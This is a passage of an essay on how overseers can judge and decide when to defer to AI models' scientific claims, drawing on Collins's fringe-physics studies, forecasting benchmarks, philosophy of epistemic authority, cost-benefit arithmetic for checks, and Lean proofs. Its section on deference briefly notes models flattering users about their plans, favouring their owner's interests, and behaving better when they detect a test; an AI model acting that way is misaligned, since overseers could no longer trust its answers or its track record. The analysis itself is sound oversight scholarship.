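Experts also rarely write down which of their colleagues' papers they ignore. Knowing which papers experts ignore is part of what Collins and Martin Weinel named "domain-specific discrimination" in *Transmuted Expertise* (2011). Collins expects models to misjudge new and disputed claims because they lack this kind of discrimination.

Overseers have to deal with such claims too. In 1992 Weber wrote to his representatives in Congress about a new theory of how sensitive his own cheap detectors were. If he was right, much more expensive laser detectors such as LIGO were a waste of money. Collins says mainstream physicists had no trouble with this claim, but asks how anyone outside physics was supposed to judge it.

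### The paper that nobody would study

At the end of 2010 a university physicist sent Collins a paper arguing that LIGO could never work. LIGO's laser beams travel through a vacuum, and the paper claimed that gravitational waves would have a detectable effect only if the light passed through an insulating material. *Rejecting Knowledge Claims* gives the physicist the pseudonym John Clapham. Collins emailed the paper to twelve gravitational-wave physicists and asked them to treat it like any paper a colleague had passed on. Ten replied, most of them senior. None had heard of the paper, one had heard of Clapham, and two had heard of the journal, *Progress in Physics*. None intended to study the paper further.

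The look of Clapham's paper did not put the physicists off, and one called it professionally done, with clear figures. They objected mostly to where it came from. Four said Clapham mainly cited himself and a few papers in the same obscure journals. The two who knew the journal said it published work that could not get through peer review. Others looked Clapham up online and found too little outside fringe journals to justify spending more time on the work. Several recognised a kind of attack on relativity that physicists had heard for decades and that, in Collins's phrase, had passed its "sell-by date".

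Only one physicist gave a purely technical reason, which was that Clapham's conclusion contradicted the physicist's own calculations from years earlier. Even those calculations relied on premises that Clapham disputed.

Physicists have to make some decisions this way because they have too much to read. One respondent had about 800 papers waiting in a folder. The respondents knew this could go wrong, and one mentioned the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein". They were right in this case, since LIGO detected a gravitational wave in 2015 with its beams in a vacuum. We cannot tell from one success how often such quick rejections are mistaken, and Collins notes that there has been little systematic study of how experts make them.

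People outside the field could not use the same clues. An experienced physicist from another specialty searched for Clapham online and saw "no obvious red flags". Collins guessed how the gravitational-wave physicists would react, but only because he recognised the attack on relativity. He had never heard of the journal or the author either, but he didn't know whether a physicist should have.

### Weber's paper and the automatic filter

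Weber's 1996 paper is a harder case because he was well known in the field. Physicists had considered some of his earlier unorthodox claims and published formal refutations of some that threatened LIGO's funding. By 1996 his credibility was so low that they no longer bothered to do either. When Collins asked people in the field about the paper, he found that nobody else had read it.

ArXiv, the website where physicists post papers before journals publish them, uses software to flag submissions that people need to check further. In *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge*, Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo (2016) put four papers through this software, including Weber's, which passed without difficulty in 2015. They conclude in the journal abstract that the filters catch fringe topics well but cannot fully acquire domain-specific discrimination.

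Passing the filter was not much of an endorsement. Even arXiv's human moderators apply a fairly low bar, asking whether a paper is of interest and value to the researchers who use the site. The filter was also far less capable than a current language model. Giving Weber's paper to a current model would not be a fair test either, because its training data may include Collins's repeated accounts of how physicists ignored the paper.

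### What the written record reveals

Collins and Thorne infer from the Clapham case that models cannot make such judgements because they lack access to physicists' conversations. They did not give a model Clapham's paper or any other fringe paper.

The inference is doubtful because many of the physicists' reasons rested on written clues. Anyone can look up how often an author cites himself and where he publishes. Clapham's latest 40 submissions to arXiv were all in its general physics section, which physicists take less seriously than the others. The journal's website carried a complaint that mainstream editors practised "deplorable censorship". Some of the physicists relied on a web search.

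Collins replies that outsiders would not know how to interpret these clues. There is no rule for how much self-citation is too much, and one of the respondents pointed out that Collins cited himself about as often as Clapham did. But a neural network could learn without a rule, from thousands of examples, which combinations of clues go with papers that other physicists never cite. It would probably have had more trouble with Weber's paper in 1996, when the main clue was that physicists had stopped trusting him, although their published refutations of his earlier work would have been a hint.

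Reading widely can also mislead. In 1999 President Mbeki urged members of South Africa's parliament to read the "huge volume of literature" online about the dangers of AZT, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby. Collins says that by then specialists hardly disagreed about giving it to pregnant women for a short time, but a few dissenters were still publishing in fringe journals. A conscientious reader would therefore have thought specialists were still divided. A model could make the same mistake if it gave every paper equal weight, and might avoid it if it had also learned who cites whom.

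Collins and colleagues came closer to testing models in their 2026 study of fringe physics. For each of two topics, they gave a custom version of GPT-5.1 ten papers from viXra, a website for work outside the mainstream. Two physicists marked the answers out of ten for correctness. The custom versions got between 0 and 2 on each question, while the standard model got between 6 and 10. But the custom versions had instructions to treat their ten papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. The low marks show that a model will follow such instructions, but give little evidence about whether it could have recognised the papers as fringe science by itself.

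The standard model got its good marks on questions that physicists had mostly settled. One question, whether a deeper law of physics explains the fine structure constant, was still open. The expert answer was "we don't know yet", but the model said such an explanation was likely. One physicist gave the model's answer 6 and the other gave it 10, their widest disagreement about any of its answers.

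The same researchers also asked several models to write a physics journal paper about an impossible discovery, in which LIGO detected a neutron star of ten solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models noticed the error. None noticed that such a heavy pair would emit waves too low in frequency for LIGO to detect. The models were not much help in spotting a bad claim, but they had been asked to write a paper, not to give an opinion. Asking them whether the detection was possible would have shown whether they lacked the knowledge or just failed to volunteer it.

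### A goat after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne tested models on a puzzle that nobody had discussed before. They based it on the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant chooses one of three boxes. One contains a car and the others contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other boxes to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant switch to the last box. The contestant should switch, because the first choice still has only a one-in-three chance of being right, so the car has a two-in-three chance of being in the last box.

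In 2023 the blogger Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still recommended switching, although the contestant could see where the car was. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right, so in April 2025 Collins and Thorne wrote a new variant in which the few survivors of an apocalypse play the game. A survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. If so, the contestant should keep the first box, which has a two-in-three chance of containing a goat. Taking the box the host has opened would be better still, if the rules allow it, because that box is certain to contain a goat.

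All 20 models gave switching as the answer, and none of their answers took into account that the prizes might have changed in value. Collins and Thorne kept ten of the answers they received from people, and all ten took this possibility into account. Of these respondents, six advised keeping the first box and one wanted the opened box.

They had received 14 human replies but rejected four, two that gave no explanation and two that disputed the solution to the original puzzle. These exclusions do not explain the result. Even if all four counted as failures, ten of 14 people would have thought of the goat, compared with none of the 20 models. However, the models were not 20 independent cases, because six were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Gemini.

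A bigger problem is that the people had a hint. Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle and its solution to them before asking the new question, so the people could guess that the apocalypse was there for a reason. The models received only the new question. In it, the survivors "agreed to play the Monty Hall game", which normally means trying to win the car, and on that reading switching is correct. The models' failure was not mentioning the other reading.

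The puzzle is also a poor substitute for a disputed scientific claim. Anyone can work out that a goat might be more useful than a car, but an outsider in 1996 could not have learned by that kind of reasoning that physicists had stopped reading Weber.

Collins and Thorne predicted that models would handle the puzzle differently in a year or two. No one seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models. A pass would be hard to interpret, because it could come from people's discussion of the puzzle or from better reasoning.

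Some models still failed similar puzzles in 2026. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a Monty Hall variant in which the contestant should not switch, and several models recommended switching. When the study compared classic and altered problems, models that did not reason step by step before answering did worst. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models averaged 84.9% on genuine riddles but only 50.7% on riddle-like questions with literal answers. On the literal questions, the models looked for a clever reading when the obvious one was right, the opposite of their mistake about the goat. A model trained always to expect a twist would pass Collins and Thorne's test but do worse on these.

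Some tests of this kind exaggerate how often models fail. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses famous puzzles that people changed to make them trivial. These people were told to check that large models still got each new version wrong, and to try another change if not. Puzzles chosen this way show that the weakness exists, but the failure rate on them is partly a result of the selection.

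### Forecasting experiments

Asking a model to predict the result of an experiment is a more direct test of its judgement about unsettled science. In BrainBench, an early example, models and neuroscientists had to tell the real summary of a study from one with altered results. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that the models did better, and that further training on neuroscience papers improved their scores. But a model could do better on this test just by knowing what published neuroscience usually finds.

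*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test of 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments came from papers published after March 2025, later than the models' training data, and the models could not search the web. Fifteen models got between 14% and 26% right, while specialists answering questions in their own subfields got about 20%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions and getting all the others wrong would have scored 10% to 13%.

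The specialists were much better than the models at knowing when they could make a prediction. Both rated how feasible it was to answer each question without doing the experiment. The specialists were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% when they gave the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. Because the specialists scored only 20% overall, they cannot have given the top rating to more than about a fifth of the questions, but their predictions on those questions were useful.

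The models also did better on questions that specialists had rated as predictable. The specialists' ratings were therefore a better guide to whether a model's answer was right than the model's own assessment of the question. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer ones have since overtaken, so the gap may have narrowed.

Another result from the same study bears more closely on domain-specific discrimination. The models' accuracy rose by about three percentage points when specialists supplied relevant findings from earlier research, but usually fell when the models wrote their own background notes. Every model's existing knowledge covered more than 70% of the facts on the specialists' lists, and most models did better when the lists included those facts than when the researchers removed them. Part of the models' difficulty seems to have been selecting the knowledge relevant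 to the experiment.

Newer models have done better at predicting experiments in machine learning. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to programs that perform tasks such as recognising dog breeds, then tested the changes. Five models predicted the new scores. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 76% of the time.

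They were worse at predicting how much a change would matter. Opus 5.5's predictions had an *R*² of 0.49, so the real results accounted for about half of the variation in them. Under a simple statistical model, running only its top-ranked idea would give, on average, √0.49, or 70%, of the improvement from the best idea, with both measured from the average idea. All five models underestimated large changes.

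A model's success on one task was a poor guide to its success on another. Opus 5.5's forecasts had an *R*² of 0.94 for a program that detects toxic comments and 0.39 for one that recognises dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. Someone who had checked GPT-6 Astra's forecasts on its best task would have had good reason to trust it, but would have been badly wrong to do so on its worst.

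### Judgement or familiarity

Researchers can rule out memorisation by testing a model on unpublished ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a system two research ideas and asked which would work better. The system combined a specially trained GPT-4.1 with a program that looked up papers. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, well ahead of 25 experts. On unpublished ideas, it was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so memory of published results cannot explain most of its success.

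Familiarity in a broader sense is much harder to rule out. A model that has read about thousands of experiments can notice that a new one resembles them. Bansal and colleagues' tasks came from old public competitions, and the models had probably read a lot about what worked in them. Forecasts that draw on this familiarity can still be useful, since human experts also rely on experience of past experiments. But it suggests that forecasts will be least reliable for the most unusual claims, where an overseer also has the least evidence to judge by.

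In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. According to a later version of the research, many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended. But the model was predicting the reactions of ordinary people, whose opinions fill much of its training text, an advantage it doesn't have when predicting how detectors or cells will behave.

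Practice at forecasting may also help. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained on the known outcomes of competing ideas matched or beat leading general models at forecasting which idea would succeed. But few fields keep such clear records of which ideas succeeded.

All these studies left out the step that Collins cares about, which is deciding whether to take a claim like Clapham's seriously. Someone had already judged the experiments worth running or the papers worth including. Forecasting also differs from domain-specific discrimination because a forecaster has to be right about the world, whereas Collins's physicists had to know what their colleagues would consider worth reading. A model might correctly predict that Weber's link between gamma rays and gravitational waves would not hold up, without knowing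 that physicists had stopped reading him. The member of Congress who received Weber's letter would have found that prediction more useful than knowing how physicists regarded him.

It would be fairly simple to test both abilities together. Researchers could collect new papers from mainstream and fringe sources, before anyone had cited them, and ask models and specialists which ones deserved a day's study and which results would survive the next few years. Half the judges would see the papers without author or journal names. If the specialists did much worse without the names, that would mean they rely heavily on reputation. If a model did equally well with and without them, it would be judging the physics or the writing style, and the later results would help to show which.

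## When an overseer may defer

The members of Congress who received Weber's letter had to decide whom to believe, and a theory of what expertise consists of would not have settled that for them. A reviewer of Collins and Evans's *Rethinking Expertise* in American Scientist (2008) thought interactional expertise a promising idea, but objected that it "does not tell a juror, political official, voter or medical patient" which fields bear on a case, which experts to trust, or how much interactional expertise would be enough. One example was the thousands of lawsuits over possible birth defects from Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Judges had to decide whether to hear from epidemiologists, people who had tested the drug on animals, or chemists who had studied its structure.

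Collins deliberately left this question out. He studies how scientists come to agree that something is true, and he argues that an analyst who starts by deciding which experts are right has assumed what the study was supposed to explain. Philosophers who write about trust in experts usually start from the position of a juror, who has to reach a verdict and can't wait for the experts to finish arguing, as a sociologist can.

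### Believing without the evidence

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a person can rationally believe something without personally having any evidence for it. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never done the research, could not do it without years of training, and might not understand it if they read it. Hardwig thinks their belief is rational because they have good reasons to believe that the researchers have good reasons. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each of them would hold a smaller share of the evidence.

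Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams examined more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a particular number in the paper was calculated.

Hardwig concludes that laypeople should usually not make up their own minds on a question that experts have studied. They can raise objections, but only the experts can tell whether an objection is any good. His main exception is for experts who have something to gain, are lying, or are covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument without trusting the person who made it. If the experts are divided, Hardwig advises laypeople to suspend belief. Laypeople who can't do this should admit that they are choosing on some basis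 other than reason.

On this account, a chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence. A model is occasionally at the end of the chain, as Claude was when it found the 3SUM algorithm. More often it passes on what doctors or physicists have found. An overseer then needs reasons to believe both that the specialists know the answer and that the model has reported it correctly. The specialists' good reputation supports only the first belief.

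### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that trust need not be as blind as Hardwig had made it sound, because a novice who can't judge an expert's reasons may still be able to learn something about the expert. He listed five kinds of evidence that might help a novice choose between two supposed experts who disagree. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, applied these and six other criteria to models and concluded that a model can be a credible expert in the right circumstances. DuVall's standard is low, since an expert who meets any one criterion counts as at least minimally credible. Goldman's five kinds of evidence also vary greatly in how well they work for models.

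Goldman starts with the experts' arguments. A novice can seldom tell whether the technical premises are true, but might notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts this as a modest sign of greater expertise. He is more doubtful about quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too. DuVall finds that even the modest sign fails for models. Human experts often stay silent when they have no good answer, so an answer is some evidence of expertise, but a model can produce a plausible reply to almost any objection, whether or not a good one exists.

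Agreement from other experts seems like stronger evidence, but Goldman shows that it can be worth nothing. Suppose a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes. Hearing the same opinion from a hundred of them is no better than hearing it from the guru. To see why, let X and Y be two advisers who both assert a claim H. Together, their assertions multiply the odds that H is true by

[P(X asserts H | H true) ÷ P(X asserts H | H false)] × [P(Y asserts H | X does, H true) ÷ P(Y asserts H | X does, H false)]

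If Y is just as likely to go along with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. This holds even if Y goes along with X only 40% of the time.

Suppose a model is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions of a certain kind, and an overseer starts with even odds on a claim. The model's endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, which raises the probability to 90%. If an equally accurate adviser whose mistakes are unrelated also endorses the claim, the odds are multiplied by 9 again and the probability rises to nearly 99%. But if the second adviser is a copy that agrees with the first model 95% of the time when the first is right and 90% of the time when the first is wrong, its endorsement multiplies the odds by only 0.95 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.06, and the probability stays at about 90%.

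Copies of a model are slightly more useful than the guru's followers, because a model chooses its words partly at random. If ten runs give the same answer, that answer is probably not a fluke. But a mistake that comes from the training text or the training method will tend to appear in all ten. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes too. All 20 models that Collins and Thorne tested overlooked the possibility that a survivor of the apocalypse might want the goat.

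A model's agreement with specialists raises a similar problem. DuVall counts in a model's favour that its answers usually match the consensus in its training data. This makes the model a good source for what the consensus is. But if the model learned the opinion from the specialists, an overseer who has already heard from them should not count its agreement as further support. Goldman would give that agreement extra weight if the model had reached the answer partly independently, for example by doing its own calculation or by checking the specialists' argument and finding no flaws.

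Goldman's next kind of evidence is other experts' opinion of the expert, including credentials such as degrees. An examiner who passes a medical student can assume that the student could have answered many other questions too. This assumption is much riskier for a model, which may have seen the exam questions in training, and whose abilities can vary sharply between tasks that look alike to a person. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts of machine-learning experiments, for instance, were excellent on one task and almost worthless on another. Specialists' approval is still evidence if they have checked the model's answers to the kind of question the overseer is asking. The specialists need to work in that field, because outsiders who marked answers about gravitational waves could hardly tell physicists from sociologists.

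Goldman also tells novices to look at what an expert stands to gain. He cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A model has no money at stake, but the company that controls it does, and could train it to favour certain answers. DuVall adds that models pick up biases from the people who wrote their training text. Goldman thinks a bias that runs through a whole field is harder for a novice to notice than one person's financial interest, and a bias in training text is usually the harder kind to notice.

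According to Goldman, track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can often check one without being an expert, because many claims become easy to check later. Few people could work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone standing there then will know. Somebody who keeps getting such predictions right must have knowledge that others lack. The same is true of a mechanic whose repairs keep working, because there are far too many possible repairs for luck to explain it.

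Track records lose the least value as evidence when the expert is a model, and they are easier to collect. Goldman notes that a juror can't collect the records of rival witnesses during a trial, but an overseer can give a model hundreds of old cases in an afternoon and compare its answers with what happened. The model must not have been able to read about the outcomes, and the record applies only to the version tested. Goldman reasons that the students of a proven expert probably have similar expertise, but a new model can be worse than its predecessor at some tasks.

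### Should the model's word replace one's own reasons?

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, holds that when the evidence shows that a source is more reliable than the person consulting it, the source's belief should replace the person's own reasons and not just be added to them. She calls this the pre-emption thesis and models it on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority. She allows that even a satellite navigation system can be an authority in this sense.

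The main argument for pre-emption is that it makes the overseer more accurate. Suppose a model gets 90 of every 100 yes-or-no questions right, an overseer working alone gets 70 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the model will be right on 27 of those. An overseer who always follows the model gets 90 right, while one who overrules it in a random half of the disagreements gets 80. Overruling the model helps only if the overseer can recognise some of the 7 cases in which it is wrong.

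The philosopher Arnon Keren objects that a person can also withhold judgement, instead of believing or disbelieving. Someone who disagrees with an authority might do better to withhold, though they would sometimes miss a truth. Zagzebski replies that the authority can withhold too, so a person should believe or withhold as the authority does. This works if the authority knows when to withhold. In SciPredict, the specialists had a good idea of which experimental results they could predict, but the models did not, so a person who followed Zagzebski's rule with the models would believe them at the wrong times.

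Her account also has an odd consequence for a source that contradicts itself. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, she holds that a person's reason for adopting an authority's belief does not depend on what the belief is. If the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had reason to believe that instead. A human expert usually has one opinion at a time, but a model may answer yes to a question and no when it is reworded. If the model counted as an authority, an overseer who asked only once would have reason to believe whichever answer it gave, without knowing that it might also give the opposite one.

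Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, argues that pre-emption, or replacing one's own reasons with an authority's, gives problematic results when a person and an authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. The person would have to give up reasons that the authority shares. Lackey, in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, argues that people should neither always replace their own reasons with an authority's nor always add the authority's reasons to their own.

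In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) thinks that pre-emption is more dangerous with AI systems than with human experts. People may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered whatever they know. Human experts also show signs of failure, such as hesitating or contradicting themselves, and Lange thinks AI systems lack clear signs of this kind. That is less true of current language models, many of which express doubt and show some of their reasoning. But the doubt is useful only if a model expresses more of it when it is wrong, and the SciPredict results give reason not to assume that it does.

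Lange proposes that people defer by default but withhold or reconsider if any of four things is true:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The person has relevant evidence that the system probably did not consider.

Lange presents this as a "total evidence" view, on which the system's answer adds to a person's reasons without replacing them. In ordinary cases, both this view and Zagzebski's imply that the person should believe the system. The four exceptions are ways to recognise when overruling it might help. For example, a funding officer who knows that a railway is about to open beside the proposed detector can tell the model and ask again. The first exception is harder to apply. A question can look like thousands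 that a model has answered correctly but differ in one detail that changes the answer, and noticing that detail may take expertise the overseer lacks. Lange accepts that few current systems will easily qualify for deference, but thinks some carefully tested medical imaging systems come close.

Some philosophers deny that AI systems can be authorities at all. Rico Hauswald defended the possibility of "artificial epistemic authorities", and Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replied that language models cannot be authorities if nobody can hold them accountable. Hauswald answered in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, asking in his title why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that no level of accuracy gives an AI system genuine expertise. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social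 epistemology of AI-based science*, sees a problem for science as a whole. Philosophers largely agree that scientists who work together need to trust each other, not merely rely on each other, and that only accountable agents can be trusted in this way. But many fields now use opaque AI tools that are not accountable agents.

An overseer can rely on a thermometer without holding it accountable, so these arguments do not rule out acting on a model's answers. But accountability gives people some assurance when they rely on an expert. A structural engineer who could lose their licence over a collapsed bridge has a strong reason to be careful, and to tell the client when a question is beyond them. An overseer who relies on a model has to get that assurance some other way.

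### Three conditions for deferring

The surviving parts of these theories suggest three conditions for acting on a model's claim without checking it. The model should have a track record on similar cases, any errors it makes should be noticeable, and neither its training nor its owner's interests should give it an incentive to mislead.

The record has to be long enough to show that the model is as accurate as the overseer needs. A model that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 59 cases in a row right, so it takes roughly 59 straight successes to be confident that the error rate is below 5%. For 1%, it takes about 300. These figures assume that the cases are a fair sample of the ones the overseer will face. A record on clearly written exam questions is weak evidence of how the model will handle questions from people who don't know which details to include, like the novices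 in the laboratory trial.

A model's good record means little if its errors would have gone unnoticed. A hospital that never follows up its patients will record no failures, however bad the advice it takes. Errors also need to be noticed soon enough for someone to act on them. A mistake in a computer program may appear within seconds, but one in a bridge may take thirty years, and by then the same model could have advised on a thousand more bridges.

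Even a long record of visible successes may not predict how a model will answer a question on which someone would gain from a wrong answer. Suppose a model has answered a thousand questions about accounting software correctly, and a customer then asks whether to switch from its developer's software to a competitor's. The earlier answers are weak evidence about this one, because the developer had nothing to gain from getting them wrong. Training can also create an incentive, since a model whose raters preferred agreeable answers may have learned to tell users that their plans are good. A model that could tell a test from real use might also behave better in the test, so the most useful record comes from ordinary work.

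Fluency meets none of these conditions. Among people it is decent evidence of experience, because it is hard to acquire. Collins needed years among physicists to talk as they do. A model writes fluently about nearly everything, including subjects on which it has no record of being right. Fluency also makes errors harder to see, since a clumsy sentence would have made the reader pause. And if training has rewarded a model for pleasing people, we should expect fluent and confident answers from it whether or not they are true. Goldman cites a warning from the legal scholar Scott Brewer that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. Companies that compete to sell pleasant and persuasive chatbots have created such a market.

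### When a check is worth its cost

A model often meets the conditions only partly, and the overseer must decide whether to check its claim. Suppose the model is right with probability *p*, and acting on a wrong claim causes a loss of *L*. The average loss from acting without a check is then (1 − *p*)*L*.

A check costs *c* and catches a share *d* of the wrong claims. It also raises a false alarm about a share *f* of the right ones, and each false alarm costs *F*, because the overseer gives up a good plan. Compared with acting on the claim unchecked, the check is worth

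(1 − *p*)*dL* − *pfF* − *c*

on average. The first term is the harm it prevents, the second is the harm from false alarms, and the third is its price.

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on a matter where a mistake would cost $1,000. A reviewer charges $20, catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of sound claims. Each wrong rejection costs $200. The review prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $40 of harm, while wrong rejections cost an average of 0.95 × 0.05 × $200 = $9.50. After subtracting that and the $20 fee, the overseer gains $10.50 on average, so the review is worth buying.

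If the reviewer catches only 40% of errors and nothing else changes, the harm prevented falls to $20 and the review loses $9.50 on average. With these costs, a reviewer must catch at least 59% of errors to be worth hiring. A review can therefore lose money even when the model is no more reliable than before and its mistakes are just as harmful.

When a check is not worth its cost, the overseer must either defer or not act. Suppose that acting on a correct claim gains $200, which a false alarm would forfeit, and acting on a wrong one loses $1,000. If the claim is 95% likely to be correct, deferring is worth 0.95 × $200 − 0.05 × $1,000 = $140 on average. Not acting is worth $0, so the overseer should defer. If the benefit were only $40, deferring would lose $12 on average, and the overseer should not act. Buying a weak check in that case would make the result worse than not acting, though it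 may make the decision feel more responsible.

A check can be worth its fee and still leave the overseer worse off than not acting, because the formula only compares checking with deferring. If a mistake would cost $100,000, even the reviewer who catches 40% of errors prevents an average of $2,000 of harm for a $20 fee. But the errors the reviewer misses still cost $3,000 on average, far more than a $200 benefit.

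The hardest number to estimate is usually *p*. An overseer who thinks the model's accuracy is equally likely to be 90% or 98% can use the average, 94%, for a single decision, which makes a check by the better reviewer worth $18.60. If many similar decisions lie ahead, early checks are worth more than the formula gives, because they also show which figure is right. It makes sense to keep checking a random few of the model's answers after routine checks are no longer worth their cost, since its accuracy may shift if the model or the questions change.

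### A textbook fact, a bench procedure and a frontier dispute

The table applies this reasoning to three kinds of claim. The probabilities and dollar amounts are invented for illustration. In every case, acting on a correct claim gains the overseer $200, acting on a wrong one costs $1,000, and not acting is worth nothing.

| Claim | Model is right | Check catches errors | False alarms | Cost of check | Average value of deferring | Average value of checking first |
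|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook fact | 99% | 90% | 1% | $1 | $188 | $194 |
| Bench procedure | 60% | 90% | 20% | $20 | −$280 | $36 |
| Frontier dispute | 50% | 40% | 5% | $20 | −$400 | −$225 |

Suppose the funding officer asks how a more powerful laser would affect a detector's sensitivity at high frequencies. The answer is in textbooks, and the officer can test the model on hundreds of similar questions. Anyone who opened the book would see an error, and hardly anyone would gain from a wrong answer. All three conditions hold, so deferring is reasonable. Looking the answer up is still slightly better in the table, but only because a lookup costs just a dollar. If it cost more than about $7, the officer should believe the model. The main danger is that the officer's question differs slightly from the textbook's and the model answers the textbook's. For example, GPT-4o gave the usual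 answer about Schrödinger's cat even though the user had said that the cat was already dead.

A bench procedure, such as a model's changes to a method for growing cells, is a much worse candidate for deference. Models have a shorter record with such changes, and a good record in one laboratory may not hold in another with different equipment. But many errors show quickly, so the laboratory can try the procedure on one dish before using it on a hundred. In the table, this trial turns an average loss of $280 into a gain of $36. Its false-alarm rate is high because a beginner can spoil a sound procedure through clumsy handling and then blame the instructions. The trial would also leave some errors undetected, because a dish can look healthy but contain the wrong cells, which only a test designed to identify them would reveal.

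In a frontier dispute, such as whether a new kind of noise will ruin a planned detector, the officer can hardly estimate *p*. Few similar disputes have ended, so the model has little track record for the officer to examine, and a mistake might not show until the detector is running. Interests may also be hard to trace, because people who want their own detectors funded wrote much of what the model has read on the question. Hardwig's advice to suspend belief fits this case. In the table, asking for a cheap review is much better than deferring but still loses $225 on average, so the officer should not act on the claim.

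However, suspending belief can have consequences of its own. When President Mbeki treated the safety of AZT as an open question, pregnant women went without the drug. Suppose that delaying the detector would cost $300. The review rejects the claim 22.5% of the time, and each rejection now causes that delay, so the average loss from checking first rises to about $293. That is still slightly better than losing $300 by not acting or $400 by deferring. If a noise measurement on a prototype caught 90% of errors for the same $20, the average loss would fall to about $118. If delay cost nothing, checking first with that measurement would gain $25 on average, and the officer could act on the model's claim if it passed.

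## Checking claims one could not have made

Some claims are much easier to check than one about a detector's noise. If a model's claim is that three particular numbers from a list of a million add up to zero, anyone can check it by adding them, however hard they were to find. But if the claim is that no three numbers in the list add up to zero, the overseer must repeat the whole search or find some other reason to believe it, such as a proof.

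### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians traditionally check proofs by reading them, but nobody can read everything they rely on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". One way around it is a formal proof, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking, and Lean is the most popular program for it among mathematicians. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from what came before, no matter who wrote it or how well they understood it.

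Writing formal proofs used to take too long for everyday use. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

The following month OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but these three had none, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Lean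 would probably have caught the error, because a step with the wrong sign does not follow from the one before. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formal proofs as it obtained them.

But a manuscript can come with Lean code that proves something else. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but uses "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem too weak would be more dangerous. If someone accidentally limited it to numbers below 10, Lean would accept a fairly easy proof, and a reader who saw only that the proof had passed would think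 it covered all numbers.

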